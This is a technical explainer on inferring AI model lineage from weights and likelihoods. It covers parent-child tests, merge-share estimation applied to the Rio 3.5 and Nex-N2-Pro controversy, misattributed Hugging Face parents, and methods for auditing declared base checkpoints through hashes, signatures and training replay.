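The two overlaps can also help distinguish siblings from a parent and child. If a parent has three children whose updates are equal in size and at right angles to each other, the overlap is 0.5 at each of two siblings when the third is the witness. For the parent and one child, the overlaps are 0 and 0.71. Li and colleagues therefore use the lower of the two overlaps, taking a low value as a sign of a parent and child and a high value as a sign of siblings.

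The tester has to set the threshold using families whose structure is already known. On families not used to set it, the cosine version had an AUC of 0.898 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on parent–child pairs and on siblings) of 82.4%. The version with 16 directions had a balanced accuracy of only 68.6%.

A lightly trained sibling can look almost exactly like a parent, so a tester may be unable to tell a base from a light fine-tune of it. For example, if one sibling's update is a tenth as large as those of the other sibling and the witness, the overlaps are 0.01 and 0.70. *modelDNA* handles such cases by declaring a tie when two related candidates fit a model almost equally well, as Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3 sometimes do.

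If the base is known, the tester can also use overlaps to put a chain of fine-tunes in order. For each checkpoint, the tester computes the cosine between the direction back to the base and the direction to each of the other fine-tunes, then averages the cosines. If three updates are equal in size and at right angles to each other, the average rises from 0 for the earliest checkpoint to 0.35 for the second and 0.70 for the latest. Li and colleagues trained five such chains, each on general-knowledge questions, then chat, then medical questions, and the method ordered all five correctly.

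### Lineage trees from likelihoods

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to determine which model descends from which without using the weights. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood a model assigns to its training examples, and its descendants inherit part of that increase. The tester gives every model the same examples from each training task and records the examples' average log-likelihood per token, which requires grey-box access.

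For a possible parent and child, the tester then computes the change on each task. If the link is right, the child should have improved on one task only, the one its developer used in the last step. The score is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. The method, TRACE-Edge, chooses the tree whose links have the highest total score.

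Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths and then trains the result on translation. The maths step raises the log-likelihood of maths examples by 0.5, and the translation step raises that of translation examples by 0.3. The link from the maths model to the final model scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and the link from the base to the final model scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The link from the final model back to the maths model scores −0.3. The maths model's link to the final model scores highest, so the test picks the maths model as the parent.

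But if the maths step had raised the log-likelihood by 0.9, the base would have scored 0.6 and been picked instead. This is a realistic problem because Ogawa and colleagues found far larger increases for maths than for their other tasks.

In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine models, the method found the right parent for 74.0% of the models when the tester had the actual training examples, but only 55.8% when the tester had other examples of the same tasks. A simpler method, which links models with similar outputs and works outwards from the known base, got 62.0% and 50.7% respectively.

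These conditions were favourable because the tester knew the base and all the possible training tasks, and no tree had a missing model. When Ogawa and colleagues linked models by weight distance instead, they recovered every link in every tree, and knowing the base then determines the direction of each link. An inspector with the weights therefore has little reason to use likelihoods for this purpose.

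### Family trees from Spanner

Ritch built trees of 117 models from Spanner's distances and from those of PhyloLM, which compares generated text. Ritch counted a family (a model and all its documented descendants) as recovered if a single branch separated exactly those models from the rest.

Spanner recovered 35 of 49 families with neighbour joining, a standard way to build trees, and 40 with NeighborNet, which can also represent conflicting relationships. PhyloLM recovered 20 with neighbour joining and 19 with NeighborNet.

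Ritch also tested groups of three models from the same lineage. In the table, one model is "between" two others if it is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

| Expected result | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings are closer to each other than to a cousin | 95.3% | 34.1% |
| A common ancestor is between descendants on two branches | 74.5% | 67.9% |
| The middle model in a line of descent is between the other two | 80.8% | 82.7% |

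The sibling result comes from only 85 groups, many of which share models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 100%. Spanner was better at grouping close relatives than at putting the parent in the middle. This may be another effect of light training. If one child has barely changed, it and the parent are almost equally far from its sibling, so a small error in the distances can reverse their order.

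Spanner's trees are also undirected. They show which models belong together, but the tester must use other evidence, such as release dates, to decide which model is the root of each tree.

### Possibly misattributed parents

Ritch then checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models looked unrelated to their listed parents, with distances of 1.5706, almost the maximum. They were gemma-2-2b-it-mic, listed under Google's gemma-2-2b-it, and Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, listed under Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Heavy pruning and retraining could also explain the Llama result, since Spanner misses the known link between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B for that reason.

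Other models were related to their listed parent but closer to another model. For these, Ritch also measured the typical relative difference between corresponding attention and MLP matrices.

| Model | Listed parent | Closest match | Difference from listed parent | Difference from closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPO (eight runs) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.5% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | Disctil-Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.3% | 0.1% |
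| Dualmind-Qwen-1.7B-Thinking | DualMinded-Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7% | 0.1% |

Qwen3-1.7B differs from its own base by 9.4%, and the FRPO models differ from their listed parent by about the same amount. The simplest explanation is that the developer started from the base and listed the chat version by mistake. The pruned model seems to have the opposite error, with the base listed although the developer started from the chat version. It is also an exact copy of another upload by the same user, and that upload has "Qwen3-1.7B" without "Base" in its name.

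The evidence is weaker for Dualmind because its closest match could be its parent, its child or a sibling, and the distance doesn't show which. Ritch doesn't say that any of the listings are wrong, but says these examples were not hard to find.

### Unreliable labels

Such errors also affect the reported accuracy of lineage tests, because most of the labels come from model cards. In their work on MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues analysed over 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origins. After reading 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models' cards named the actual parent. Many named only the original base. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on the site specify a parent.

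A model card that skips a generation lists a grandchild as a child, which may explain some of Witness Overlap's errors. Li and colleagues list three preference-tuned models as children of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the cosines between their updates are at least 0.9999. Separate training from the base would be very unlikely to produce such similar updates, so the three models probably started from the same intermediate checkpoint, perhaps Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The updates of OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, both listed as children of Qwen3-8B, have a cosine of 0.9985, so the same thing seems to have happened there.

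Two supposed fine-tunes of GPT-2, one for Malayalam and one for simple stories, have updates with a cosine of 0.965. This would be expected if their developers had used GPT-2's architecture but trained from scratch, because both "updates" would then consist mostly of removing GPT-2's weights. These three groups account for 10 of the cosine version's 73 errors, so some of those errors may be due to incorrect labels.

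A method can also score well on a benchmark by copying the base model named in the model card. HuggingBench tests whether a method can identify a given model's base, but its copies of the model cards often still name it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) measured how much this helps, using a score of 1 for ranking the right base first, 1/2 for second and so on. A method that uses only the known links between models averaged 0.549. Moving the models named in the card to the top of its ranking raised the average to 0.831. Using the card this way helps fill in a catalogue, but it can't check whether a developer's declaration is true.

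For its benchmark, modelDNA relies on documents from the organisations that published the models instead of Hugging Face's optional and unverified parent field, but this covers only 15 models. Researchers can be sure of each model's parent if they train the models themselves, as Ogawa and colleagues did. But their family trees were much more uniform than real ones, because every model in a tree had the same training settings and none was a merge.

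## Detecting merged and partly inherited models, and the Rio 3.5 case

A merged model has at least two parents, so it doesn't fit a family tree that gives each model only one. A tester who has the weights of every candidate parent can estimate how much each one contributed. In June 2026 the Chinese lab Nex-AGI did this for Rio-3.5-Open-397B, a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government. It reported a mixture of about 60% of its own model, Nex-N2-Pro, and 40% of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The city's IT company, IplanRio, had credited Qwen but not Nex. IplanRio confirmed the merge and apologised, saying it had uploaded the wrong file.

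### Estimating the mixing share

Let R be the suspect's weights, and let Q and N be those of two candidate parents. In the simplest kind of merge, every weight in R is the same weighted average of the matching weights in Q and N:

R = aN + (1 − a)Q,

where a is N's share. Subtracting Q from both sides gives R − Q = a(N − Q), so the suspect lies on the straight line from Q to N.

Real files won't fit this equation exactly, if only because of rounding. The tester therefore looks for the value of a that leaves the smallest remainder, which means minimising

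‖(R − Q) − a(N − Q)‖² = ‖R − Q‖² − 2a⟨R − Q, N − Q⟩ + a²‖N − Q‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the least-squares estimate

a = ⟨R − Q, N − Q⟩ / ‖N − Q‖².

Suppose Q = (1, 2), N = (2, 4) and R = (1.6, 3.2). Then N − Q is (1, 2) and R − Q is (0.6, 1.2). Their dot product is 3 and the squared length of N − Q is 5, so a is 3/5 = 0.6, and R − Q equals 0.6(N − Q) exactly.

If R were (1.8, 3.1) instead, a would still be 0.6, but the mixture would leave a remainder of (0.2, −0.1). This remainder is at right angles to N − Q, so no other mixture of Q and N could account for it. It might come from rounding, further training or a third parent.

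The cosine c between R − Q and N − Q measures how well the mixture fits. The part of R − Q that the mixture doesn't explain is √(1 − c²) times as long as R − Q. In the second example, this leftover is still 16% as long as R − Q, even though c is 0.986.

Subtracting Q first is essential. Two separate fine-tunes that each moved 2% away from the same base, in perpendicular directions, would have a raw cosine of 0.9996 because both still consist almost entirely of the base's weights.

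A tester with several candidates has to estimate their shares together. Suppose two candidates differ from Q by (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the suspect differs from it by (0.8, 0.3). Testing the candidates one at a time gives shares of 0.8 and 0.55, which add up to more than 1. Fitting both at once gives 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for Q. Leaving out a real parent can inflate the shares of its relatives.

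### Telling a merge from other relatives

A share of 0.6 doesn't prove a merge. The suspect could also be a checkpoint saved partway through the training that turned Q into N. The cosine helps tell these cases apart, because training rarely moves in a straight line. The table shows what to expect if separate stretches of training produce updates at right angles to each other.

| How the developer made R | Estimated share of N | Cosine |
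|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Q separately | 0 | 0 |
| Saved a checkpoint partway from Q to N | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned N, with an update half as long as N's | 1 | 0.89 |
| Mixed 60% of N with 40% of Q | 0.6 | 1 |
| Made the same mixture, then trained it with an update a fifth as long as N's | 0.6 | 0.95 |

The tester should calculate both numbers separately for each tensor. Suppose a developer takes half of a model's layers from N and half from Q, and N's update is equally large in both halves. Over the whole model, the share is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.71, the same as a checkpoint saved halfway would give. Checking each layer reveals the splice, because each layer's share is either 1 or 0.

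DARE, a merging method that randomly discards part of an update and scales up the rest, can also give misleading results. If a developer discards 90% of N's update and multiplies the remainder by ten, the estimated share is about 1 and the cosine is only 0.32, which makes the model look like a heavily retrained descendant of N. But 90% of the weights would exactly equal Q's, which heavy retraining wouldn't produce.

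A good fit doesn't show which model came first. If R lies 60% of the way from Q to N, someone may have made R by mixing Q and N. But someone could equally have made N by adding 1.67 times the update from Q to R to Q. Ritch made a model this way, adding 1.5 times the chat version's update to a base. Determining the order requires release dates or traces of one developer's own training.

A cosine of 0.993 between two updates to a tensor of ten million weights would at least rule out chance. The cosine between unrelated updates has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. Here that is about 0.0003, so 0.993 would be more than 3,000 standard deviations from zero.

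Real fine-tunes of one base are slightly more similar to each other than random numbers are, but Li and colleagues found cosines near 0.993 only for a few pairs whose recorded parent was probably wrong.

### The release of Rio 3.5 and Nex-AGI's accusation

IplanRio presented an earlier family of six open models, Rio 3 Open, in April 2026. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) quotes a press report in which the company's president said the company had taken Qwen and modified it. Rio-3.5-Open-397B was announced on the weekend of 13–14 June, according to Gonçalves' *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (2026).

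Rio 3.5 has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* preserves a copy of the original model card, which lists the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B" and describes training to make its reasoning more efficient.

On 14 June, Nex-AGI published its accusation as an issue on its own GitHub page. Writing for the lab, the GitHub user 00INDEX called Rio's weights a direct element-wise merge and reported finding no evidence that IplanRio had done any training. The issue presented evidence from both the model's behaviour and its weights.

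IplanRio's service gave the model a system prompt that identified it as Rio. Nex-AGI removed this prompt and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers (79%) and never called itself Rio. It also recited a description of Nex-AGI as an alliance built by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and others.

This was a good reason to look further, but IplanRio could have produced the same behaviour by distilling Nex into Qwen. There is no reason to expect, though, that distillation would have moved Qwen's weights in almost exactly the same direction as Nex-AGI's own training did.

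The weights did lie in that direction. According to 00INDEX, the same blend appeared in all 60 layers and every component, and other fine-tunes didn't fit the formula. AkitaOnRails gives the figures for four components, which we can use to calculate the size of the leftover.

| Component | Estimated share of Nex | Cosine | Leftover, relative to Rio's difference from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen separately for each token | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% |
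| Table that produces the output scores | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% |
| Linear attention (a cheaper variant) | about 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% |

A checkpoint saved partway between Qwen and Nex would probably have a cosine of around 0.76 at these shares, so a merge is a much better explanation.

But the recipe was probably not exactly 60% Nex and 40% Qwen, although Nex-AGI called it "exact" in a post on X. The shares for the experts varied by only about 0.0016, and their average was about 18 times that far from 0.6. The attention shares were also slightly higher than the expert shares. IplanRio may have used different proportions for different components, or a more complicated recipe than a plain average.

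The leftover also limits what Nex-AGI can conclude about training. Most public models use a 16-bit format, and rounding to bfloat16, a common one, adds an error of about 0.15% of the weights' norm. If Nex's update was around 2% of Qwen's norm, rounding would explain the entire leftover. But the reinforcement-learning updates that Shiromani measured were no larger than that rounding error, so the effect of a short run of such training could go unnoticed in the leftover.

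A tester could check this by working out the exact recipe, rebuilding the merge with the same rounding, and counting the weights that match Rio's bit for bit. A plain merge should match almost everywhere, while even light training would leave many mismatches.

IplanRio confirmed the merge that Nex-AGI reported, but the exact proportions seem to depend on Nex-AGI's word alone. AkitaOnRails judged the evidence strong but didn't repeat the analysis. tarruda, who offers a compressed copy of the model in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, credits both parents and notes that the reported proportions are unverified.

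### IplanRio's reply and the missing replacement

IplanRio changed the model card about an hour after the accusation, according to AkitaOnRails. The corrected card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B followed by on-policy distillation from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and learns from the stronger model's assessment of them. IplanRio wrote that it had uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the distilled one, apologised, and promised to upload the right one as soon as possible. The commit history shows that IplanRio removed many of the weight files.

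By 17 June, IplanRio had given the press a fuller account. Gonçalves quotes a statement in which the company said it chose merging because it required little computing power, and that its schedule had always included further training after the merge. The company blamed an operational failure for the early release of test files.

This account is compatible with Nex-AGI's results, because a merge uploaded before distillation would show no sign of distillation. The account also implies that the original card's description of IplanRio's training didn't apply to the file people downloaded. No analysis of the uploaded file can show whether a distilled version existed at the time.

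Nobody appears to have published a test of the replacement weights. The corrected model card still describes the upload as forthcoming and doesn't link to a new version, so Nex-AGI's findings apply only to the first version.

If the replacement appears, the same calculation would partly check IplanRio's description. Distillation after the merge should increase the leftover but leave Nex's estimated share roughly unchanged, provided the new update is nearly at right angles to Nex's. For example, a share near 0.57 with a cosine of 0.95 would fit the description. That result wouldn't show whether the company did the distillation before or after the accusation. Dated training logs and intermediate checkpoints would be better evidence of the timing.

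### True but incomplete declarations

Nex-AGI overstated the case when it accused IplanRio, in its issue, of presenting Rio as an original model. AkitaOnRails found that the second version of the model card already listed Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the base. That declaration was accurate but omitted the model that had contributed more than half of the mixture.

Testing Rio against only its declared base, Qwen, would have confirmed the declaration. Rio descends from Qwen both directly and through *Nex-N2-Pro*, which Nex-AGI made by further training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Rio is therefore Qwen plus a little under 60% of the update that Nex-AGI's training produced. Comparing Rio with Qwen alone would not reveal who did that training, because any difference between the two files could be an ordinary fine-tuning update.

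To find an undeclared parent, the inspector has to compare the submitted model with other descendants of the declared base. Even simply ranking those descendants by their distance from Rio would have singled out Nex. If a merge is 57% Nex, its distance from Nex is 43% of the distance between the parents, and its distance from Qwen is 57%. The direction from Rio to Nex is also almost exactly opposite to the direction from Rio to Qwen, whereas the directions from an ordinary parent to two of its fine-tunes are nearly at right angles.

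This search only works if the inspector has access to the second parent. If Nex-N2-Pro had been private, Rio would have looked like an ordinary fine-tune of Qwen. Rio might still have called itself Nex, but a developer can train a model not to do that. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that none of the models the inspector tried is a second parent.

The omission also affected how people read Rio's benchmark scores. The original card compared Rio with Qwen, so any improvement looked like the result of IplanRio's training. In AkitaOnRails' programming benchmark, which didn't include Rio, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83, so a mixture of the two could easily beat Qwen without any new training. A comparison with Nex would have been more informative.

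Rio's licence was also a problem. Nex and Qwen both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits merging but requires anyone who redistributes the work to pass on the licence and keep the existing attribution notices. IplanRio released Rio under the MIT licence. AkitaOnRails argues that a developer may choose MIT for its own additions but can't use it to remove the conditions on the parts it inherited.

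### Models that inherit only some parts

A merge blends its parents throughout the network. Other models take only a few components from one source, such as the video and audio encoders that Naver Cloud took from Qwen. Zhu and colleagues' tests on StripedHyena and Llama 3.2 show that a tester can often work out which layers or matrices a developer kept.

Rio's draft head, an extra module that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up text generation, may be a small example. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B NVFP4*, another compressed version, disables the draft head because the head was trained for the original Qwen3.5 and works poorly with Rio's other weights. If Nex-AGI also left this module unchanged, N − Q would be zero there and the formula for the mixing share would divide zero by zero. The tester could then establish that the module came from Qwen, but not whether it came directly or through Nex.

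A single score for the whole model is a poor guide when only part of it is inherited. Suppose a developer copies one block out of 32 and trains the other 31 from new random weights. The average similarity across the blocks would be only about 3%, which could make the model look independent. But if the copied block had a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of practically zero, however ordinary the other 31 results were, and the model could look like a complete copy. Separate results for each component avoid both mistakes.

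Even complete results don't settle whether a merged or partly inherited model "descends" from its source. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence, one inherited block is enough to make two models dependent. But calling the whole model a descendant would suggest that most of what it learned came from the source, which may be false.

Upstage's Solar Open 2 is hard to classify because it reportedly reuses a small share of its predecessor, Solar Open, so describing the whole model as a fine-tune would be misleading. The size of the inherited part is also a poor measure of how much the new model relies on it. Solar Open's input embedding table has about 805 million weights, less than 1% of the model, but every token passes through it. A developer could instead copy a much larger group of experts that the new model hardly uses.

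The right threshold depends on why someone is asking. In South Korea's competition, borrowed encoders alone were enough to disqualify Naver Cloud. A licence may likewise apply to any copied part. Someone checking a declared training recipe needs to know how much of the model's learning came from elsewhere, which the share of copied weights indicates only roughly. In each case, naming a single base is less useful than declaring which components the developer reused, which checkpoint each came from and whether the developer trained them further.

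## Confirming a declared base checkpoint

An inspector who has the weights of a submitted model and its declared base can usually establish that the model descends from the base, but not that the base is its immediate parent. Suppose a developer trains a private checkpoint, P, from base B, makes the submitted model, S, from P, and declares only B. Tests comparing S with B will correctly show descent, but they won't reveal P. To determine whether there was an intermediate checkpoint, the inspector needs records from the developer, and the most useful ones must be started before training begins.

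The table sets out an inspection in order.

| Step | Result that supports the claim | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the claim in writing | The developer names one exact file as the immediate parent and lists every later stage | The claim conflicts with the developer's own model card, licence notices or logs |
| 2. Get the base from its publisher | Its hash matches the declared one | Its weights differ from those the developer declared |
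| 3. Choose tests and thresholds | The tests classify known pairs correctly | Known relatives fail, or known strangers pass |
| 4. Test S against B | The score is far beyond any independent reference pair, in nearly every block | Independent pairs score as high, or only a few blocks match |
| 5. Test rival relatives | No other candidate is closer to S than B is | Another model is clearly closer |
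| 6. Check the direction | B was public before work on S began | S is older than B |
| 7. Look for other contributors | The update from B to S resembles no other model's update | Part of the update lies along another model's |
| 8. Compare the distance with the recipe | The declared training moves B about as far | S is much further from B than the recipe could take it |

### The claim and the base file

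"Fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B" is too vague to test, because developers use the phrase for a model's earlier ancestors as well as its immediate parent, and the files in a repository can change. A testable claim gives the repository, the revision and the hash of each weight file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and two different files almost never have the same one. The claim should also list every later training stage and every other model whose weights went into S.

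*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning. Before training, the client and the provider agree on a specification that includes the training settings, the base model's name and revision, and a cryptographic commitment to its weights. Every later record carries the specification's identifier. When the researchers left the identifier out, a provider could swap the base model undetected.

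The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is an official template for a claim of this kind. It has a field for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, and another for the models that the developer modified or fine-tuned. The second field covers only models "previously placed on the market", which seems to exclude a private checkpoint like P, so a developer could name B alone and still complete the field truthfully.

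The inspector should download B from its publisher. If the developer supplied the file, it could be P under B's name, and S would then look like B after very light training. Converting or repackaging a file changes its hash, so a hash mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ. Loading both files and comparing the tensors shows whether they do.

### Choosing tests and thresholds first

A 1% false positive rate may be acceptable for testing one declared base, but it is far too high for searching a large pool of candidates. If an inspector scans 1,000 unrelated candidates at that rate, about ten will match by chance, and the probability of no false matches is 0.004%. If the pool also contains the true base, the scan will return about eleven matches, of which one is correct.

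The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, keeping the chance of any false match to 5% requires a threshold of 0.005% for each. If a score has no theoretical p-value, supporting a false-match rate that low would take about 60,000 independent unrelated pairs with no false matches, and AWM's benchmark has 90 pairs.

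The problem grows with the size of the search. Ritch suggests searching Hugging Face for models with misattributed parents, and cites a count of 441,895 text-generation models there in November 2026. At a 1% false positive rate, comparing S with all of them would produce about 4,400 false matches. Row matching is much less affected, although it works only for models of the same shape. Multiplying a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ by 441,895 to correct for the number of comparisons still leaves it below 10⁻³⁰¹.

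The inspector doesn't need to correct for searching many candidate bases, because the developer named the base before the inspector looked. But the inspector must allow for running several tests. Someone who runs five independent tests at the 1% level and reports any match has nearly a 5% chance of a false positive. The inspector can prevent this by writing down in advance the main test, its threshold and what to do if the tests disagree.

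### Testing for descent and for closer relatives

If S and B have the same shape, Zhu and colleagues' row-matching test is a good first choice, because its p-value doesn't rely on the developer's account of S. AWM or Spanner can then measure how close the models are.

Those scores need suitable reference pairs. The best pairs compare B with separately pretrained models of about the same size and date, preferably from B's own developer, since these are the unrelated models most likely to resemble B. The inspector should also test a known descendant of B that had about as much further training as S. If that descendant also scores low, a low score for S is only weak evidence against descent. A negative result leaves the claim unconfirmed rather than disproved, because heavy pruning or very long training can erase the evidence, and deliberate concealment can weaken some tests.

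The other candidate base models should include B's chat version, its earlier and later releases, its most popular fine-tunes and any model whose name S gives as its own. Ritch found several doubtful labels on Hugging Face only by comparing models with others besides their listed parents.

Dates usually settle the direction of descent when B is an old public model from another organisation. A hash published on a reliable date proves that the file existed by then. Dates are less useful if one organisation made both models, because it may have kept S private for months. In that case the inspector can use Li and colleagues' Witness Overlap, with rival candidates as the witnesses.

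To look for other contributors, the inspector subtracts B from S and compares the result with the updates of B's other descendants, as Nex-AGI did with Rio 3.5.

### The hidden intermediate checkpoint

In the example with P, the two updates add up to the one the inspector can measure:

S − B = (P − B) + (S − P).

The equation holds for any P, so you can't tell from the total where one stage of training ended and another began. A low p-value doesn't help either, because it can be just as low for a grandparent as for a parent.

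The inspector can therefore confirm from the weights that B is an ancestor of S. The inspector can try to refute the claim that B is the immediate parent, but cannot confirm it. A careful inspector would report that S descends from B and that none of the N other models compared with S was closer to it than B.

This matters because the declared final stage might be real but minor, while most of the new abilities come from the undeclared one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the same problem with training data. A developer who promises to train only on a public collection could first train privately on scraped data, then on the public collection.

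If the inspector obtains P, this problem no longer arises. S might be 0.1% of the base's norm away from P but 15% away from B, which would leave little doubt that P is the parent.

P's other descendants can also reveal it. Suppose P is 15% from B, and the developer made both S and another public model from P with separate updates of 1%. The cosine between the two models' updates from B would be about 0.996, because both contain the whole of P's update. As with the three preference-tuned descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, such a high cosine would suggest that the two models shared some training after B. It wouldn't show whether both came from P or one came from the other.

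### Comparing the distance with the declared training

Without access to P or its other descendants, the inspector has to judge whether S is too far from B. The table assumes that the hidden and declared updates are at right angles. All sizes are percentages of the base's norm.

| Declared training | Hidden update, B to P | Declared update, P to S | Distance from B to S | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
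| Reinforcement learning | 15% | 0.1% | 15.0% | Yes, it is 150 times too far |
| Small fine-tune | 3% | 1% | 3.2% | Only if the inspector can predict the distance fairly well |
| Small fine-tune | 0.5% | 1% | 1.1% | No |
| Large fine-tune | 5% | 15% | 15.8% | No |

The squares of the distances add, so a hidden update must be √3 (about 1.7) times as large as the declared one to double the total distance. If the inspector can predict the distance only to within a factor of two, a hidden update larger than the declared one could go unnoticed.

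The distance is hard to predict without the full training recipe, because the learning rate alone can change it more than twentyfold, as it did in Shiromani's fine-tunes. Ritch's training clock might help once someone has calibrated it on more models.

The learning rate gives a rough ceiling on how far training can move the weights. The Adam optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by about 0.001 at most. If weights are typically about 0.02 in size, the ceiling is 5% of the norm. In practice many steps partly cancel, and if their directions were unrelated, the total would be closer to 0.16%. A distance of 15% would be very hard to reconcile with those training settings.

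A trial run is a better guide. The inspector trains B with the declared data and settings, then compares the length and direction of the resulting update with those of S − B. For the small fine-tune with a hidden update of 0.5%, S is only 12% farther from B than it should be, which proves little. But if the trial run reproduced the declared update perfectly, the cosine between that update and S − B would be 0.89 instead of 1. Real runs differ slightly even with the same recipe, so the inspector would need at least two trials to see how much variation is normal.

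A reasonable distance between B and S doesn't show what kind of training produced S. By Shiromani's measurements, an update of 0.1% could come from reinforcement learning, preference tuning or a gentle fine-tune. Confirming the parent also doesn't show how B's own developer trained it, or which of S's abilities were distilled from another model.

### Signed records

A developer can make its declaration of the base checkpoint harder to change by signing it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that signs a model's files and lets users check that the claimed signer signed them. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, has published a model-signing specification, which it presents as a way to verify a model's integrity and provenance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

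A signature on S shows who vouched for those exact weights, but not how they were made. The developer could also sign a statement that S came from B. The signature would reveal any later change to the statement, but the statement could still be false. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that two standard formats for documenting software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic check.

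Signatures are more useful if the developer signs each checkpoint as training produces it, because this commits the developer to an order of events before anyone knows which parts an inspector will question.

### Re-running parts of the training

Training logs and intermediate checkpoints, like those Upstage showed at its public meeting, are much stronger evidence when the inspector can reproduce them. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), rerunning an entire large training run is unworkable, partly because developers won't reveal everything needed to do it. The paper describes a method in which the inspector picks a segment of the run, starts from its first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

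Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built a fuller procedure on this idea. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are successive checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the inspector's result, the error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

If both runs moved 10 units from the starting checkpoint and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. Dividing by the distance moved matters because two short runs from the same checkpoint always end fairly close together.

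Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues use less demanding checks to decide which segments to retrain. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should do best on the data from the segment that precedes it. Testing this on 1% of the data and checking the data order takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any retraining.

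One of their experiments closely resembles the problem of P. They joined the records of two GPT-2 training runs after the ninth checkpoint, as if they were a single run. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. A record presented as the full training from B to S, but missing the training of P, would contain a similar jump.

The starting point needs its own check because, as Choi and colleagues note, a developer could falsify a training record by declaring the finished weights to be the random initialisation. For models trained from scratch, they derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so the developer can't choose the initial weights. The check is easier when the developer declares a public base B, because the first checkpoint in the record must match B exactly.

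Their method can miss a small amount of extra data in a few segments, and they describe it as a set of heuristics without proven security. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the final stage of many declared recipes, in which the model generates its own training data during training.

### Exact replay

Honest reruns normally differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in varying orders. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and that tolerance could also hide small changes.

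Xia and colleagues remove the tolerance by fixing the order of the calculations. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the whole record before the auditor randomly chooses steps to replay. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. The auditor needed the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 13–50% longer.

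They also planted three faults in a 100-step fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. A random audit of ten steps caught one, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and then stopped. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

Random checks are likely to miss a single false step. If an auditor picks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of including a given step is 5%. The chance of including at least one false step is 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. A jump from B to P might be just one step in the record. The auditor should therefore measure the distance between every pair of successive checkpoints, which needs no retraining, and replay the steps with the largest distances as well as a random sample.

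Xia and colleagues tried a version of this by concentrating their checks on steps with unusual losses or updates. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the fault was skipped updates, which didn't look unusual, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. They used the known locations of the faults to decide how many steps to check, so a real auditor couldn't count on the same savings.

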